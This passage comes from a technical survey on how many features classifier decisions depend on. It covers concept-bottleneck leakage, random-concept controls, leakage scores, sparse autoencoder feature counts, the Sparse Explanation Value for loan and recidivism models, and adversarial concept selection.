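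The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the last layer uses all $k$ features. One likely reason for the high score is that a network trained on these 200 species already separates them in its activations. Random features did far worse on the same pictures with CLIP, which wasn't specially trained on these species. Another likely reason is that each species can use a different five features. If the non-zero weights fell at random, about 86% of the 512 random features would affect at least one species' score, so the comparison between species could still use most of the information in the network's activations.

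Limiting the whole vocabulary is much stricter than limiting the number of features used for each class. When Srivastava and colleagues limited Yan and colleagues' method to five attributes in total, its accuracy on birds was 3.6%. They point out that a model using random features was more accurate, but that model could use a different five of 512 features for each species.

### Labels that give away the class

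De Santis and colleagues tested the remedy in 2026 and found a kind of leakage that a small number of concepts doesn't prevent. It comes from how Srivastava and colleagues' model gets its concept labels. A language model first lists visual features for each species. An object detector then looks for each feature only in pictures of the species it was listed for. This saves a lot of computing, but it means that a picture of a woodpecker can never be labelled with a concept listed only for the goldfinch. If the detector finds that concept in most goldfinch pictures, then learning the concept is nearly the same as learning to recognise goldfinches.

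To show this, De Santis and colleagues replaced every concept name with the word "bird" followed by a random word, as in "bird pizza", and ran the whole procedure again, including the labelling. The word "bird" made the detector more likely to find something. The resulting model came close to the original network's accuracy with about 1.5 contributing concepts per class score, which would have been an outstanding result by the usual standards of brevity and accuracy.

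They then ran the detector for every concept on every picture. Accuracy fell substantially for both real and random concepts, and it was again lower with shorter explanations. Real concepts did slightly better than random ones when few concepts contributed. De Santis and colleagues' own model, which also labels concepts across classes, had a clearer advantage over random words at three to five contributing concepts, but this mostly disappeared at ten or more.

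They conclude that limiting the number of contributing concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, since models built on random words still do much better than chance. The model that scored 75.8% on birds in the table above learned from labels that depended on the species, so its accuracy doesn't show that five visual features are enough to recognise a bird.

Some models still use concept labels that depend on the class. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that separate concept lists for each class can cause leakage. They merge concepts that respond to similar pictures, so one concept can cover several classes. But their labelling rule still marks a concept as present only if the picture's class is on that concept's list. A concept shared by ten species can't identify any one of them on its own, but a few such concepts together can.

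Zhao and colleagues also propose a score that rewards accuracy with few concepts. Its penalty for vocabulary size disappears at the theoretical minimum, which for 200 species is eight yes-or-no concepts, since eight answers have 256 combinations. A model that gave every species an arbitrary eight-digit binary code would get a perfect score if it were always right, even though no digit meant anything. A very small vocabulary can therefore be a warning sign. Eight visual features that people can name are unlikely to separate 200 species, so a model that separates them with eight concepts is probably using a code.

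### Random concepts on shifted data

Random concepts may be easier to detect on data that differ from the training data. In *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a bottleneck model for linked texts, such as research papers that cite each other. It predicts a paper's field from concepts such as "Bayesian networks" or "genetic programming". As a control, they replaced the concepts with random numbers, such as "1" and "99".

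When the training and test data were alike, the random numbers did much worse than real concepts in small sets but gradually caught up as the sets grew, much like the random words of Yan and colleagues. Han and colleagues then made some classes several times more common than others in the training data, so that the test data had a different mix. The random numbers now failed at every set size. Larger sets of real concepts sometimes gave worse results, especially when there was little training data. Han and colleagues recommend 30 to 50 concepts.

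Meaningful concepts held up better, which is encouraging, but the experiment changed only how common each class was, so the result may not carry over to birds on unfamiliar backgrounds. Random numbers may also be too easy to beat as a control. A language model probably represents them similarly to one another, as it does "red wings" and "yellow wings", so they may retain less information than random words would.

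### Measuring leakage directly

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much a concept's predicted value reveals about the class with how much its true value does. For concept $i$ with true value $c_i$ and predicted value $\hat c_i$, the concepts-task leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i,y)-I(c_i,y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

Here $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class $y$ in bits, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A second score, for interconcept leakage, similarly measures how much more information two concepts carry about each other than they should.

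Suppose there are four equally common species, and two of them have striped wings. Identifying the species takes two bits, and knowing whether the wings are striped supplies one. If the predicted value for "striped wing" is different for each species, it supplies both bits, and the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

The leakage score can miss the simplest case, though. Suppose the predicted value is high for only one of the two striped species, so it has become a label for that species. It then supplies about 0.81 bits, less than the true concept does, so the leakage score is zero. Parisini and colleagues treat such cases as poor concept learning, not leakage. Concept accuracy would reveal the problem here, because the prediction is wrong for one species in four.

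Leakage can also be severe when concept accuracy is perfect. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple coloured shapes, and both predicted every concept and class correctly. They then replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, which should do no harm if the predicted values mean what they should. One model did as well as a last layer trained on true values, but the other fell short by 67 percentage points. Its last layer had learned to use the exact sizes of the predicted values, and replacing them with 0s and 1s removed that information. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this kind of shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

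Leakage fell when training put more emphasis on the concepts, but it never reached zero in models that pass on graded values. A model that rounds each concept to 0 or 1, and whose last layer learns from true concept values, has no leakage by this definition. This protects against hidden information in the values but not against bad labels. If the "striped wing" labels actually marked goldfinches, the leakage score would not reveal the error, because it compares the predictions with those same labels.

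A low score also doesn't show that the concepts matter to the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both scores to four kinds of concept model. An ordinary bottleneck model had a concepts-task leakage of 0.052, and the leakiest model had 0.108. The lowest score, 0.002, belonged to a model that predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so counting those concepts wouldn't show how it decides.

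Other recent measures use similar comparisons. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts from least to most related to the class. It adds them in that order, training one classifier on their true values and another on their predicted values. If the predicted values of nearly irrelevant concepts classify better than the true values do, they must contain extra information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the extra information with trained classifiers and finds that the estimate's stability depends on the type of classifier. The tests mainly used artificial data.

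All of these measures except the random-concept controls need true concept labels. The bird pictures have them, but most models with thousands of automatically chosen concepts don't, so De Santis and colleagues use the number of concepts to control leakage instead.

### Is leakage always bad?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. For example, a model that uses only its listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles if none of those concepts mentions scales. Users won't accept a large loss of accuracy, so the model has to get the missing information another way. On this view, leakage is benign if it fills in what the concepts leave out while each concept's own information stays in a known place where a person can correct it.

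Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that measures how well the model classifies when all its concepts have their true values. One test used bird pictures with only 22 concepts. It compared a strict model without leakage to a leaky one that had 500 unnamed activations in addition to the concepts.

| | Strict model | Leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Concept predictions (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.939 | 0.937 |
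| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |

For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five features with the largest weights. On average, the strict and leaky models shared 4.3 of the five, but only 2.0 without the extra loss term. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, so the leaky model seems to use the named concepts in much the same way as the strict one. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks why anyone should call only the strict model interpretable.

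This is a good argument for using the leaky model, but it also shows how a short list can hide what a model uses. The two lists are almost identical, yet one model is 26 percentage points more accurate. The difference must come from information that the 22 concepts don't name, and almost none of it appears in the top five. Ranking by weight hides even more, because an unnamed activation with a small weight can still contribute a lot if its values range widely, and 500 small contributions can add up.

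Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with an incomplete list can't do better. That seems right as long as the explanation is presented as partial. An explanation that names five features for a model like this should also state how much of the score comes from the unnamed activations.

### Checks for a reported number

The number of features is much more informative if researchers also report the accuracy achieved with the same number of random concepts. This control has to repeat the whole procedure, including the labelling, with random names. Renaming the concepts of a finished model would not change its predictions, so it would have missed the problem that "bird pizza" exposed. The important result is the difference in accuracy between real and random concepts, rather than either accuracy alone.

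The concepts should also be accurate on pictures the model hasn't seen, and some can be inaccurate even when the average is high. In De Santis and colleagues' test of concept predictions, their bird model was right 90% of the time on average but only 79% for the worst tenth of concepts. For the altered version of Srivastava and colleagues' model, the worst tenth scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing. If five concepts were drawn at random from a large vocabulary, there would be a 41% chance that at least one came from the worst tenth.

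This check is reliable only if the labels are accurate and do not depend on the class. De Santis and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's labels for the bird attributes with human labels and found 69% agreement when GPT-4.1 was given 25 pictures at once and 74% when it was given one at a time. Some of the disagreement is probably human error, since a single non-expert labelled each attribute.

Test images that differ from the training data can separate a concept from the class it usually appears with. The most useful images would show the concept on a species that never had it in training, or show a species that usually has it without it. If a feature named "striped wings" really detects stripes, it should respond to them on a new species, but it should not if it only identifies goldfinches.

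Finally, researchers can change a concept's value and see what happens to the decision. In one of De Santis and colleagues' examples, their model misdiagnosed a skin lesion after wrongly detecting "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting that concept to zero corrected the diagnosis. This shows that the decision depended on the value, but not that the value represented the named concept, since removing "bird pizza" would also change a decision that depended on it. A better test sets concepts to their true values. Parisini and colleagues regard a resulting drop in accuracy as proof of leakage, but warn that a good result doesn't rule it out.

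Training can also directly produce a good result on this test. Espinosa Zarlenga assigned 22 of an ordinary network's activations to the 22 bird concepts and added the extra loss term, but never trained the activations to predict the concepts. Setting these activations to the true concept values still improved the network's accuracy. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence for a model that was trained to pass it.

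## How concentrated are classification decisions?

A classification decision is concentrated if it depends on a few features rather than on many small contributions. The same calculation can look concentrated with one set of features and spread out with another, so explaining a decision with five features doesn't prove that it is concentrated.

Suppose that a class score adds up four activations, each with a value of 2. The score is 8, the four contributions are equal, and the participation ratio is 4, the highest that four features allow. Now describe the same activations with a feature along their common direction:

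$$f=\tfrac12\,(a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4).$$

A single feature with a value of 4 and a weight of 2 reproduces the score of 8 exactly. Any further features at right angles to it contribute nothing, so the participation ratio falls to 1, although the network and its decision are unchanged. A different choice of features can also spread a concentrated score across several features. If one activation of 8 makes up the whole score and three others are zero, four suitably chosen mixtures of the activations contribute 2 each.

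If features can be chosen freely, every class score in a linear last layer can be said to depend on exactly one feature. The score $w^{\top}a+b$ is the feature $w^{\top}a/\lVert w\rVert$ multiplied by the weight $\lVert w\rVert$, plus the bias. This feature explains nothing, because it is just the score rescaled, without the bias.

In practice, the choice of features is more limited, because people have to be able to name the features and many classes have to share them. But many sets of features still meet these requirements.

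In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens (words or word fragments) performed much like one trained on 500 million in reconstruction and several other tests, but the learned features became reproducible only with more data. The number of features counted for a decision may therefore differ from one autoencoder to another.

### Comparing decisions with the same features

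The count is more informative once the features are fixed. Researchers can then ask whether a model uses fewer features for a goldfinch than for a crow, whether further training made its decisions more concentrated, or whether the top five features matter more than five random ones. They can also compare two models if both use the same features. This is rare for image classifiers but normal for classifiers of tabular data, such as loan applications, because the features are the table's named columns and every model gets the same ones.

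Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, used such tables to test whether a model with many inputs can still make decisions that depend on few of them. Their measure, the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV), compares a person with a reference, such as the average or most common values among people who got the opposite decision. With $p$ features there are $2^p$ ways to mix the two, taking each feature from either the person or the reference. These mixtures form the corners of a hypercube, and moving along an edge switches one feature. If $x$ is the person, $r$ the reference and $b$ a list of ones and zeros, the corner for $b$ is

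$$x_b=b\odot x+(1-b)\odot r,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. For a person whom the classifier $f$ places in class 1, the two versions of the measure are

$$\mathrm{SEV}^{+}=\min\{\lVert b\rVert_0 : f(x_b)=1\},\qquad \mathrm{SEV}^{-}=\min\{\lVert 1-b\rVert_0 : f(x_b)=0\},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the entries that are not zero. SEV+ starts at the reference and counts how many of the person's features it takes to get the person's decision. SEV− starts at the person and counts how many features have to change to the reference value before the decision flips. They are the sizes of the smallest sufficient and flipping sets when the reference supplies the missing values.

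In Sun and colleagues' loan example, an applicant rents, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high school education. The reference has a mortgage, a loan of $5,000 to $10,000 and a bachelor's degree. Taking each of the three features from either the applicant or the reference gives eight combinations, or corners. The two values they give, together with the corners they describe, determine the prediction at all eight.

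| Housing | Loan | Education | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | Low (reference) |
| Rent | $5,000–10,000 | Bachelor's | Low |
| Mortgage | $5,000–10,000 | High school | Low |
| Rent | $5,000–10,000 | High school | High |
| Mortgage | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | High |
| Rent | Over $10,000 | Bachelor's | High |
| Mortgage | Over $10,000 | High school | High |
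| Rent | Over $10,000 | High school | High (applicant) |

The larger loan alone turns the reference into a high risk, so SEV+ is 1. No single change makes the applicant a low risk, but a smaller loan together with either a mortgage or a degree does, so SEV− is 2. A program finds these values by checking all single changes, then all pairs, and so on. This usually takes milliseconds because the search stops early.

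### Few features without a sparse model

Sun and colleagues used German Credit, a collection of loan applications with 20 features each, to test four classifiers that they had not trained to have a low SEV.

| Model | Accuracy | SEV+ | SEV− |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, lasso penalty | 74% | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| Logistic regression, squared penalty | 73% | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Small neural network | 76% | 1.04 | 1.58 |
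| Boosted decision trees | 75% | 1.10 | 1.58 |

The last three models used up to all 20 features, yet most of their decisions needed only one or two by either measure.

A low SEV+ alone is little evidence that a decision is concentrated in a few features. Suppose that a positive score means high risk, the reference scores −0.1, and each of an applicant's twenty features adds 0.2. Giving the reference any one of those features makes its score positive, so SEV+ is 1. But the applicant scores 3.9, and it takes all twenty changes to bring that below zero, so SEV− is 20. The twenty features contribute equally, and SEV+ is low only because the reference's score was already close to zero.

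Low values of both measures are much better evidence of concentration. If the score is a sum, every feature pushes in the same direction, and both measures equal 1, a single feature outweighs all the others combined, because it can overcome the reference's negative score alone and the others together cannot. For the logistic regression with a lasso penalty, an average SEV− of 1.29 means that at least 71% of the explained decisions had a value of 1. The conclusion is weaker when features push in opposite directions, but many of these decisions do seem concentrated.

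The number of features needed to change a decision also depends on how they are chosen. On COMPAS, a collection of criminal records for predicting reoffending, Sun and colleagues ranked the features with two popular importance methods, LIME and SHAP, and changed them in order of importance. Changing the decision this way took about half of the model's seven features, more than with a direct search for the smallest set.

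Sparse weights made little difference to SEV+. On Adult, a dataset for predicting people's income levels, a logistic regression with 88% zero weights had an average SEV+ of 1.95, compared with 2.30 for one with hardly any zero weights. Sun and colleagues also trained models to lower SEV+ directly. Their training loss rewards a model when copying just one of the person's feature values into the reference is enough to produce the person's decision. This brought the average to 1.00 with almost no loss of performance and without setting any weights to zero.

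It is less clear that the trained models became more concentrated. For linear models, Sun and colleagues proved that the region where SEV+ is 2 or more has a volume proportional to

$$\prod_{j=1}^{p}\left|\frac{g(r)}{\beta_j}\right|,$$

where $g(r)$ is the reference's score and $\beta_j$ the weight of feature $j$. Each factor is the distance that one feature has to move to reach the decision boundary alone. Larger weights shrink this volume, but so does a reference score closer to zero. The more general training loss usually allows the reference a predicted probability of up to 45% before it adds a penalty. A model could therefore reach an SEV+ of 1 for everyone partly by making the typical person a close call, as in the example with twenty equal features. Sun and colleagues checked that the trained models did not simply put fewer people in class 1, but this doesn't rule out a shift of the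 reference towards the boundary.

### How much the reference matters

One objection to SEV is that its value for the same person and model can change with the reference. Sun, Wang and Rudin (2024) accept this in *Improving Decision Sparsity* and point out that SEV− tends to be small when the reference is far away, since each switched feature then changes more. For example, a single change might be enough to approve a 21-year-old's loan if it lengthens the applicant's credit history from 3 years to 15, but this is unrealistic because the history would have to start at age six.

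They propose several ways to choose a better reference. One is to cluster the people with the opposite decision and use the centre of the nearest cluster. Another is to move the reference slightly in whatever direction lowers the model's score. For decision trees, they treat every leaf with the opposite decision as a possible reference. They also suggest switching more features until the result resembles real people in the data, which can make the explanation longer.

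For one applicant in a credit dataset, the average reference and the nearest cluster each required three changes, the adjusted reference two, and the tree method one. The tree method applies only to decision trees, so its figure presumably describes a different model. The way the method is defined also keeps its figures low. The paper proves that the figure is exactly 1 whenever a leaf with the opposite decision branches directly off the person's path through the tree, which is common.

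The new references make the explanations more realistic and don't always make them longer. On three datasets, including German Credit, the nearest cluster sometimes gave both a closer reference and a lower SEV−. However, the adjusted reference lowers the count by changing the comparison, not the model, which confirms the objection. SEV can show that one model needs fewer changes than another from the same reference, but its value depends on the reference as well as the model.

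### Keeping and removing concepts

Sun and colleagues regard SEV as most useful for tabular data, where every feature has a meaning. For image classifiers, researchers usually rank the concepts by contribution, then either keep only the top few or remove those few. Shi and colleagues ran both tests on their bottleneck model, which adds up five concepts to get each class score. The model's accuracy on ImageNet was 81.7% before any concepts were removed.

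| Number of concepts | Keep only the top ones | Keep only random ones | Remove the top ones | Remove random ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

The top three concepts alone were enough for almost full accuracy, and few pictures were still classified correctly without them. The random concepts did fairly well because Shi and colleagues drew them only from concepts with a positive contribution, and a typical picture has about ten of those. Results on birds were similar. Accuracy was 76.5% before any changes, 72.6% with only the top three concepts, and 7.6% without them.

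These decisions are clearly concentrated, but Shi and colleagues trained the model to use five concepts, so the result doesn't show that the underlying CLIP network is equally concentrated. However, they report that the top two concepts still dominated when the model could use every concept.

Shi and colleagues also removed the 70 lowest-ranked of the 370 bird concepts without retraining, and accuracy fell by eight points. On ImageNet, they could remove more than half of the 4,751 concepts without any loss of accuracy. The bird model evidently uses different concepts for different pictures, and few of them can be removed without lowering accuracy.

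Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one autoencoder on the activations of three vision networks to find concepts the networks share. They also trained a separate linear ImageNet classifier for each network, then gave it the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the activations. When the reconstruction used only the ten shared concepts that contributed most, the classifiers chose the same label as with the full reconstruction for 62% to 88% of pictures, depending on the network. When only those ten were removed, the classifiers still chose the same label for 26% to 48%.

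Ten concepts are often enough, but for a quarter to a half of the pictures the remaining concepts are also enough. The test compares against the full reconstruction, which captured only about 60% of the variation in the activations. The test therefore can't show how much the classifiers would normally rely on the variation that the reconstruction missed.

Removing a single feature may not change a classification. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 study of an aircraft recognition network, found that switching off eight hand-picked features one at a time never changed the predicted label. Blurring the image regions where these features responded weakened the evidence for the label, generally more than blurring random regions did. The network apparently used those regions, but several features represented them together.

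### Earlier tests on single units

Researchers ran similar tests on individual network units before sparse autoencoders became popular. In 2014, Pulkit Agrawal, Ross Girshick and Jitendra Malik looked for "grandmother cells", units that each recognise one kind of object. They found something close to this for a few classes, such as bicycles, but most classes needed dozens of filters from the layer they studied. In 2020, David Bau and colleagues removed units from a 512-unit layer of a network that recognises scenes. After they removed the 20 units most important for a class, the network could barely tell that class from the others. Removing the other 492 did much less harm.

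These studies found moderate concentration, with dozens rather than hundreds of units per class. But units are only one possible choice of feature, and the five x-features of Qi and colleagues approximated a class score better than hundreds of selected activations did.

### How many autoencoder features does a classification need?

Sparse autoencoder features are easier to name than units, but the number of features a decision depends on still varies with the autoencoder. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports ImageNet accuracy with different numbers of active features. The new design in the table lets the number of active features vary with the input.

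| Features switched on | Standard autoencoder | New design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 15.8% | 33.5% |
| 10 | 22.2% | 42.1% |
| 50 | 34.9% | 60.0% |
| All 49,152 | 63.7% | 65.1% |

The two autoencoders are almost equally accurate with every feature on, but with only ten features, the new one is nearly twice as accurate as the standard one. A researcher using the standard autoencoder would therefore conclude that ImageNet decisions are spread over many more features than a researcher using the new one would. This is the same effect as in the example of the four activations, now in real data. Even with the new autoencoder, keeping only ten features loses about a third of the accuracy, so five or ten features are not enough for many pictures.

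Text classifiers may need fewer, partly because they often have only a handful of classes. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) looked for 20 concepts in each of several classifiers built on language models. Averaged over four text collections, its method scored between 96% and 98% in recovering the classifiers' accuracy. The researchers set the number at 20, and those concepts cover the whole task, so 20 is only an upper limit on how many of them a single decision needs.

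In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), only 8 of 6,144 features can be active on each token, but a 50-token text could activate up to 400.

Features also differ greatly in how often they matter. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) trained a sentiment classifier on 512 autoencoder features and compared them with artificial copies that had no connection to the labels. The highest-scoring feature was active on 74% of the texts, but another high-scoring feature was active on only 5%. The rare feature may be decisive, but only for the few texts that contain it.

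### Short explanations of spread-out decisions

A small sufficient set doesn't show that a decision is concentrated, because other sets of features might also be sufficient. Suppose a decision is spread as evenly as possible across ten features, each contributing 1 to the goldfinch score, while the canary score stays at 2.5. Any three of them are enough to keep the goldfinch label, so the decision has 120 different three-feature explanations, yet changing the label requires removing eight features.

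Now suppose that one feature contributes 9.1 and the other nine contribute 0.1 each. The total is still 10, but there is only one smallest explanation, and removing its single feature changes the label. The number of smallest explanations and the size of the smallest flipping set distinguish the two decisions much more clearly than the explanation lengths, three and one.

Real vision networks also often have many alternative sufficient sets. Canizales and colleagues found hundreds for an average picture of a car. Some of them are probably near-duplicates, since a vocabulary with both "harbour" and "bay" can produce two explanations from much the same evidence.

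A few explanations applied to most pictures. For each of the four groups of pictures in the main results, such as correctly recognised cars, at most five explanations together covered every picture under at least one way of removing concepts. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more pictures than longer ones. The search may exaggerate this advantage, because one algorithm checked every set of up to two concepts but none exhaustively checked larger sets.

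The tests may also overstate the influence of single concepts, because one method of removing concepts changes only the part of the activations that the vocabulary describes. If the network still predicts "ship" when "harbour" is the only concept left, it may also be using information that the vocabulary doesn't cover.

### Training a classifier to decide from selected concepts

Another approach restricts the classifier to a small set of concepts, so that nothing outside the set can affect the last step. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2026), Turan, Asadulla and colleagues jointly train three networks called Merlin, Arthur and Morgana. Merlin selects a fixed number of a picture's concepts to help Arthur recognise the class. Arthur receives only the selected concepts and can abstain instead of choosing a class. Morgana selects concepts from the same picture to make Arthur choose a wrong class.

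Morgana is there to prevent a kind of cheating. Without an opponent, Merlin could select "sky" for every goldfinch and "branch" for every canary, and Arthur could learn to read the label from the selection. With Morgana in the game, this code would fail, because Morgana could select "sky" in a picture of a canary. Arthur's training loss combines the two situations,

$$L_A=(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{Merlin}}+\gamma\,L_{\text{Morgana}},$$

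where $\gamma$ sets how much resistance to Morgana counts.

Turan and colleagues fixed the number of concepts at 12 for artificial scenes and 32 for photographs. On ImageNet, the classifier, Arthur, was right 67.0% of the time with Merlin's concepts, compared with 68.6% for a linear bottleneck model and 76.0% for a ResNet-50. On COCOLogic, where logical rules about the objects in a photo determine its class, Arthur was right 75.4% of the time and the ResNet-50 65.8%. Morgana almost never got Arthur to choose a wrong class on ImageNet, but this is less impressive because Arthur also succeeds by declining to answer.

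The method comes with a mathematical guarantee about how much the selected concepts reveal. Take one class, and let $q$ be the average probability that another picture with the same selected concept values gives the same answer to whether it belongs to that class. The selection then leaves on average at most

$$H_b(q)=-q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits of uncertainty about that answer. At $q=0.99$ this is about 0.08 bits. But deriving $q$ from Arthur's error rates requires two assumptions that researchers generally can't check from data. Turan and colleagues therefore treat the theory as motivation and don't measure the guarantee in their experiments.

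The results show that one can train a good classifier to decide from 32 concepts per picture. They don't show that 32 is the smallest number that would work, or that an ordinary network uses so few.

### Shortcuts, fragility and auditing

A classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as a background that usually accompanies one class, may base each decision on very few features. So forcing a model to use few concepts doesn't necessarily remove shortcuts. Turan and colleagues tested this with artificial scenes in which, for example, grey cubes went with one class during training but not in the final test. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from pictures with the shortcut to pictures without it. A larger drop suggests a stronger reliance on the shortcut.

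| Training pictures without the shortcut | Linear bottleneck | Nonlinear bottleneck | Merlin and Arthur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three classes, none | 5.1 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Three classes, 1% | 5.3 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Three classes, 20% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Seven classes, none | 5.1 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| Seven classes, 1% | 5.3 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Seven classes, 20% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Selecting concepts gave no consistent advantage when every training picture contained the shortcut, but it clearly helped when only 1% of the pictures, about a hundred, did not. A small set of concepts seems useful once the training data contain some evidence against the shortcut.

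Concentrated decisions can also be fragile. In the bottleneck model of Shi and colleagues, removing the single strongest concept lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 59.9% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 43.2% on birds. If the model gets that concept wrong, it will often get the label wrong too.

The same dependence makes mistakes easier to correct. When Shi and colleagues slightly raised the values of concepts that an object detector had found in the picture, the ImageNet model corrected 41% of its mistakes but got 2.7% of its previously correct labels wrong. Raising the values four times as much corrected 53% of the mistakes but made 17% of the correct labels wrong. The correction rates are probably too high. When labelling training pictures, the detector searched only for concepts listed for the true class. If it did the same here, the concepts it found partly revealed the correct label.

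Short explanations can help auditors spot suspicious concepts. Canizales and colleagues found "fairy" and "coal" among the explanations that applied to the most satellite images of annual crops. These concepts would give an auditor reason to investigate, but they wouldn't show that the network uses anything like coal. The researchers suspect that some of the odd concepts come from errors in translating between each network's activations and CLIP's.

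In their first paper, Sun and colleagues also used SEV to check how far decisions depend on characteristics that a person can't change. They trained a linear model on the COMPAS records and searched for explanations that didn't change age or sex. For 34% of the decisions they explained, no such explanation existed. Even with every other feature at its reference value, the prediction stayed the same. After they retrained the model to have short explanations that didn't change age or sex, this share fell to 3%, the average number of features in an explanation fell from 3.2 to 1.3, and accuracy fell from 68% to 65%. The number of previous offences then appeared in almost every explanation. But the model could still use age and sex, and they warn that leaving such features out of the explanations may hide a bias.
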